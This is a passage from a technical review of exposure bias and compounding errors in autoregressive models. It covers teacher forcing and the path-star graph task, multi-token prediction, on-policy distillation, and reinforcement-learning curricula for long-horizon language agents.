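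Whether this removes the exponential decay depends on how $k$ grows. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$, or stops growing. But their cited evidence is that about 5% to 10% of tokens are key, and a fixed share means that $k$ grows in proportion to $n$. With a share of 9%, the decay is still exponential but eleven times slower, and the probability is back down to about 0.0001 at 10,000 tokens. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

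Their argument from majority voting is also weaker than it looks. They say uniform compounding errors cannot explain why sampling many solutions and taking the most common answer improves accuracy on mathematics problems. But if each of 100 steps fails with probability 1%, about 37% of solutions are still right. The failed solutions may end in many different wrong answers, in which case the right answer is easily the most common.

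Some errors do more harm than others, and this is true of actions as well as tokens. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of language models that carry out tasks with software tools, describes a run with 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them changed anything outside the run. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

### What the growth in task length implies

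If every step fails independently with probability $e$, a model completes half of all tasks that take about $0.69/e$ steps. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% increases this length from 69 steps to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) is named for this effect, in which a gain that looks negligible on a one-step test can multiply the length of task a model can complete.

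*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an estimate that the length of task models can complete half of the time, measured by how long a human would need, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Seven years at that rate is twelve doublings, a factor of about 4,000. This growth refutes any prediction that compounding errors limit autoregressive models to a fixed task length, but it is compatible with the formula if $e$ has fallen by the same factor.

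A better test compares tasks of different lengths for the same model. With a constant error rate, the tasks a model completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time, because $\ln0.8/\ln0.5=0.32$. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found roughly a fifth, so success falls off at somewhat shorter task lengths than the formula predicts. Exposure bias would have the opposite effect, because errors that make later errors more likely do less harm in short tasks. A simple explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and models begin to fail the hard ones at shorter lengths.

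The time a task takes a human is a better measure of its length here than the number of actions, because mistakes create extra actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty.

### Measuring exposure bias in text

He, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, measured the effect directly by giving language models openings of either true text or text the models had generated, then comparing the quality of what the models wrote next. The difference was small and did not seem to grow with longer openings. If exposure bias were severe, the continuations of true text should have been much better, and the difference should have grown. The models could often recover even from a badly damaged opening.

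Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached a less comforting conclusion with another measure, excess accumulated error. It uses the divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of a reference, such as a stronger model. If the average divergence is $\epsilon$ per token on true text, then $l$ tokens should accumulate $l\epsilon$. Let $A(l)$ be what they accumulate on text the model wrote itself. The excess is

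$$\frac{A(l)-l\epsilon}{l\epsilon}.$$

For example, an error of 0.1 per token should add up to 5 over fifty tokens, so if it adds up to 7, the excess is 40%. Arora and colleagues found that errors did accumulate and that this was associated with poor text. Perplexity, the standard measure of a language model, doesn't capture this accumulation because it is based on predictions made from true text.

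The two results are compatible. The study by He and colleagues measured the quality of the continuation, and a model can drift away from the reference distribution while still writing acceptable text. The excess is a ratio, so a very accurate model can have a large excess but a small total error. Recent work on distillation, which trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher, still relies on the premise behind this measure. In *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) plot the accumulated error of a student trained on fixed text and find that the gap between true and self-generated openings widens with length.

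Recovering from an error should be harder when each step depends on exact earlier results. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, the model receives a table of words and numbers. At each turn, it must look up the given words and add their numbers to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so it isolates execution. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn.

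Accuracy per turn still declined over the run. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the more likely the model was to make a new one, even though the researchers scored each turn only on whether it updated the previous total correctly. They call this the self-conditioning effect, and it is exposure bias in a strict sense because errors make later errors more likely. Making the model larger did not remove the effect, but letting it reason at length before answering did. The effect also appears in more realistic tests, including web shopping. Accuracy still declined somewhat when the history contained no mistakes, so a long context also reduces accuracy by itself.

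A model can fail at a long task for reasons other than exposure bias. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on four-step workflows, which it learned perfectly. The model then completed only 25% of eight-step workflows and none with sixteen steps. The paper also measured accuracy at each step when all earlier steps were correct. Beyond the fourth step, accuracy was 68.8% in the eight-step workflows and 50.4% in the sixteen-step ones. At those rates, the model would get the last four steps of an eight-step workflow right 22% of the time, and the last twelve of a sixteen-step workflow almost never. The errors it made when earlier steps were correct are therefore enough to explain the failures. The model lacked practice with later steps, and training it directly on the longer workflows changed the result.

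### A large gap in audio

Exposure bias is much easier to see in audio. In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025) trained models to turn tokens of noisy speech into tokens of clean speech. The table gives the word error rate, in per cent, of a speech recogniser transcribing the results. The first three columns are for the autoregressive model, and the last is for a model that predicts each token without using earlier outputs.

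| Type of token | True past tokens | Own past tokens | Own past tokens, after refinement | Not autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec (acoustic) | 18.3 | 37.5 | 24.0 | 30.2 |
| DAC (acoustic) | 27.3 | 56.0 | 31.7 | 31.2 |
| WavLM (semantic) | 20.8 | 27.7 | 22.8 | 22.4 |

With acoustic tokens, which record the fine detail of the sound, the error doubled when the model had to use its own output. Della Libera and colleagues explain that the model predicts several acoustic tokens at once for each moment (four in these tests), so at least one is more likely to be wrong. If each were wrong 5% of the time, 19% of moments would contain an error.

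Even an ideal model would score better with true past tokens, because they contain information about the clean speech that the model lacks in use. That part of the gap isn't exposure bias. But most of the gap closed after refinement, which means switching off teacher forcing for the last five epochs (passes through the data), so those models could evidently have handled their own output earlier if they had trained on it.

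This simple remedy probably works because Huszár's objection is weak here. Each noisy token has one corresponding clean token, so the target stays correct whatever the model produced before. Even with refinement, the autoregressive model was only competitive with the simpler one. It did clearly better with EnCodec tokens and slightly worse with the other two.

### A task that teacher forcing fails to learn

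The argument about compounding errors during generation assumes a model that predicts well from true text. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that teacher forcing sometimes fails to produce such a model. Their example is a graph with several arms that meet at a start node. The model receives a shuffled list of links, the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path from start to goal.

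Take a start node 7 with two arms, 7–3–9–4 and 7–5–2–8, and let the goal be 8. The answer is 7, 5, 2, 8. The easy way to find it is to work backwards from the goal, because only one node leads to 8 and only one leads to that node. Teacher forcing instead breaks the answer into separate predictions:

- Given 7 and 5, predict 2. The model only has to find the link that starts at 5.
- Given 7, 5 and 2, predict 8. The same trick works again.
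- Given only 7, predict 5. Two links start at 7, so the model has to know which arm leads to the goal.

The revealed part of the answer makes every prediction but one trivial. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the trick, training on the later nodes no longer helps it learn to trace a path. Only the first choice still requires tracing one, and a partly correct method doesn't lower the loss there. If each of five backward steps could use any of ten operations, the model might have to find one combination out of 100,000.

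The table gives the percentage of correct paths for GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model, after training on 200,000 graphs. Path lengths include the start node.

| Graph | Teacher forcing | First choice only | Whole path at once | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
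| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With teacher forcing, the model did no better than choosing an arm at random, although it fitted the training graphs perfectly and the test graphs had the same shape. A smaller transformer and Mamba, a recurrent model, failed in the same way. When started on a random arm, the models followed it to its end almost every time, except on the graphs with twenty arms. Errors did not build up along the path. Given the correct first node, the small transformer remained accurate even on paths of 40 nodes.

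The models in the second column had to predict only the first node. They did just as badly, which supports the view that the cheat reduces the task to that one hard prediction. For the third column, the researchers replaced the answer in the model's input with dummy tokens, so it had to predict every node from the question alone. The model learned the nodes from last to first and solved the easier graphs. Reversing the answer removed the difficulty altogether, since every next node is then easy to find.

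Predicting the whole path at once is direct multi-step prediction. It can raise accuracy in this task because one-step training doesn't reach the right solution, even though the one-step loss has its minimum there. The extra targets give training intermediate steps towards that solution, whereas in chaotic systems a longer horizon makes a good minimum harder to reach. The bias that favours direct prediction in partly observed linear systems doesn't explain the gain, since the model here receives all the information it needs. The extra targets are not always enough, and the smaller models trained from scratch learned almost nothing with them.

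It is unclear how far the failure extends beyond this task. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that it affects stories whose ending the writer must plan before the beginning, but they tested neither this conjecture nor any very large model. In three-digit addition, predicting all the digits at once sped up learning, though less than writing the answer backwards.

Models can learn the task on these graphs with teacher forcing in other set-ups, as Frydenlund showed in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024). In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Frydenlund found several ways to make it solvable for the usual kind of language model. Frydenlund agrees that the extra supervision causes the failure, but thinks the task is hard because it is so minimal that it leaves no simpler subtasks to learn first. Ordinary text contains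 many such subtasks, so the graphs may exaggerate the problem.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction applies a milder version of the same idea to ordinary text. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) gave a transformer $n$ output heads instead of one. The heads all use the same internal representation of the true text so far. The first predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after it, and so on. The training loss is the sum of the heads' log losses.

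Training a model to predict several tokens at once gives it targets further ahead, but every head still starts from true text, so the model never sees its own output during this training. The method can therefore encourage planning, but it can't teach the model to recover from its own mistakes.

The heads also predict independently of one another. On the text with two cities, the first head gives "New" and "Los" half the probability each, and the second does the same for "York" and "Angeles". Sampling from both heads would produce "New Angeles" as often as "New York", just as scheduled sampling does in the worst case. This is harmless because developers either discard the extra heads after training or use them to draft a few tokens that the main head then checks. Drafting makes generation up to three times as fast.

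The benefit of multi-token prediction depended strongly on model size. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models with 300 million to 13 billion parameters on code. The smallest did worse with multi-token prediction, while the largest solved 12% more problems on one programming benchmark and 17% more on another than a comparable one-token model.

For models with 7 billion parameters, predicting four tokens worked best on those two benchmarks, so the best horizon was again between one step and the longest tested. When the models read single bytes instead of tokens, predicting eight bytes worked best. Eight bytes are only two or three tokens, so the number of steps is a poor guide to the horizon, as it is for weather models with different time steps. On multiple-choice questions in ordinary language, predicting two tokens made no difference and predicting four made the results worse, although summaries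 improved.

DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from December 2024, predicts only one extra token. Its extra module receives the true next token before predicting the one after it, so it would not confuse the two cities. However, it still trains on true text rather than the model's own output. DeepSeek gave the loss on the extra token a weight of 0.3 for most of the training and 0.1 at the end. In use, the main model accepted the drafted second token 85% to 90% of the time, which made generation about 1.8 times as fast.

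*Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2025) compared two ways to change the horizon while training small models. One schedule starts by predicting one token and adds more, and the other starts with several and reduces them to one. Both improved the models. The second produced better text, but its extra heads were no longer useful for drafting. Unlike the curricula for physical systems, the schedule that worked better here shortens the horizon. This may be because predicting distant tokens helps shape the internal representation, but competes for a small model's limited capacity once it has to specialise in the next token.

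A longer target may also make output more varied. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses small open-ended tasks in which the model has to make a hidden choice before it starts writing. Models trained to predict the whole answer at once gave more diverse and original answers than those trained to predict only the next token.

### On-policy distillation

To learn from its own errors, a model needs a correct target after them. A larger teacher model can supply one, because it can continue any text. On-policy distillation, which Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues developed in a 2024 paper of that name, works as follows:

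1. The student writes a response.
2. The teacher reads it and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. The student adjusts its probabilities towards the teacher's, and the process repeats with new responses.

This is close to DAgger, with the teacher as the expert. It avoids the flaw in scheduled sampling because if the student generates "New" where the reference has "Los", the teacher still predicts "York" next. The usual version doesn't pass gradients through the student's sampled tokens, so it has no long chain of derivatives either.

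The student has to generate text throughout training, which is slow. *DISTILLLENS* (Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tradeoff, in which training on fixed text is efficient but causes exposure bias. The teacher's feedback can also be poor if the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would write.

For models that handle images and text, Chen and colleagues found a compromise that needs less computation. After each prefix of the true text, the student samples four candidates for the next token and learns to match the teacher's predictions for the token after each candidate. The student therefore trains one step away from true text, as in the pushforward trick, and a single pass handles all the candidates. The full method improved on ordinary distillation by a relative 2.6%, but part of that gain comes from a separate component for images.

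### Reinforcement learning and the length of the task

Reinforcement learning needs no teacher and no reference text. The model writes a complete response or carries out a task, and receives a reward $R$, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The gradient of the expected reward is

$$\mathbb E\Big[R\sum_{t}\nabla\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p$ is its probability under the model. Bachmann and Nagarajan observe that this amounts to teacher forcing on the model's own answers, weighted by their reward. It removes exposure bias and replaces the exploding derivatives of a rollout with a different difficulty, which is that successes become rare as tasks get longer.

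Suppose a model gets each step right 70% of the time and attempts every task 16 times. On a four-step task, about four attempts succeed. On a sixteen-step task, each attempt has a 0.3% chance of success, and all 16 fail about 95% of the time. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each attempt with the average for the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails.

*h1* (2025) analyses a simplified model of this kind. If step $j$ succeeds with probability $\sigma_j$ given that the earlier steps did, the chance of completing $H$ steps is $s_H=\sigma_1\sigma_2\cdots\sigma_H$, and its derivative with respect to $\sigma_j$ is $s_H/\sigma_j$. If each of sixteen steps succeeds 70% of the time, this derivative is 0.005. The paper proves that the number of attempts needed per update grows exponentially with $H$ when training directly on the full length. A curriculum avoids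 this because the earlier steps are reliable by the time training reaches step sixteen. If each of them succeeds 98% of the time, the derivative for the last step is 0.74.

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too, so Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (accepted at ICML), built tasks that have the same rules and require the same reasoning but differ in how many actions they take. They found that length alone could make training severely unstable, which they attribute to the difficulty of finding successful runs and of working out which actions deserve the credit.

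*Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) found that GRPO's success rate was 76.7% on short tasks and 53.5% on long ones. During training, between 39% and 47% of attempts were partly successful but earned zero reward, the same as complete failures. GRPO also rewarded an action in one run and penalised the same action in the same situation in another, depending on what happened later.

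There is no general law for how fast the noise grows with length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, notes that the variance of the gradient also depends on how the actions are correlated and on which runs the model produces. One way to avoid the problem is to stop assigning credit to single actions. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) makes small random changes to all the parameters and keeps the changes that make complete runs succeed. On Sudoku, its runs stayed close to the shortest solution, while those of a GRPO variant accumulated unnecessary turns.

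Kim and colleagues instead shorten the task, either by letting the model use actions that combine several steps or by dividing the goal into subgoals. Both methods made training more stable on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. In the example above, if each action replaced four steps and were as reliable as a single step, the chance of completing the sixteen-step task would rise from 0.3% to 24%.

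Other groups keep the long tasks but build up to them gradually. *AGENTGYM-RL* increases the number of interactions allowed during training, and *KLong* (2026) extends the time limit. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) starts the model near the end of recorded successful runs, then moves the starting point earlier.

Examples can also be too long in supervised training on recorded runs. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) varied example length from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens for models that work in a computer's command line. An intermediate length worked best. The shortest examples made the model stop too early. The model trained on the longest examples recovered well from problems but often kept correcting scripts that already worked. On one task it took almost twice as many rounds as the model trained on 8,000-token examples and succeeded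 in three of eight attempts, compared with five of eight. Eight attempts are too few to establish the difference in success, but its successful runs were also longer on average across the whole test.

Kim and colleagues report that models trained on shortened tasks also did better on longer versions they had never seen. This doesn't always happen, since the small model trained on four-step workflows failed completely at sixteen steps. That model learned by imitating correct steps, while Kim and colleagues' models learned from the results of their own actions, but the tasks also differ. Later steps in the workflows involve more accumulated material, while Kim and colleagues designed their tasks so that every step follows the same rules. Short training is more likely to carry over when a long task only repeats what a short one already requires.
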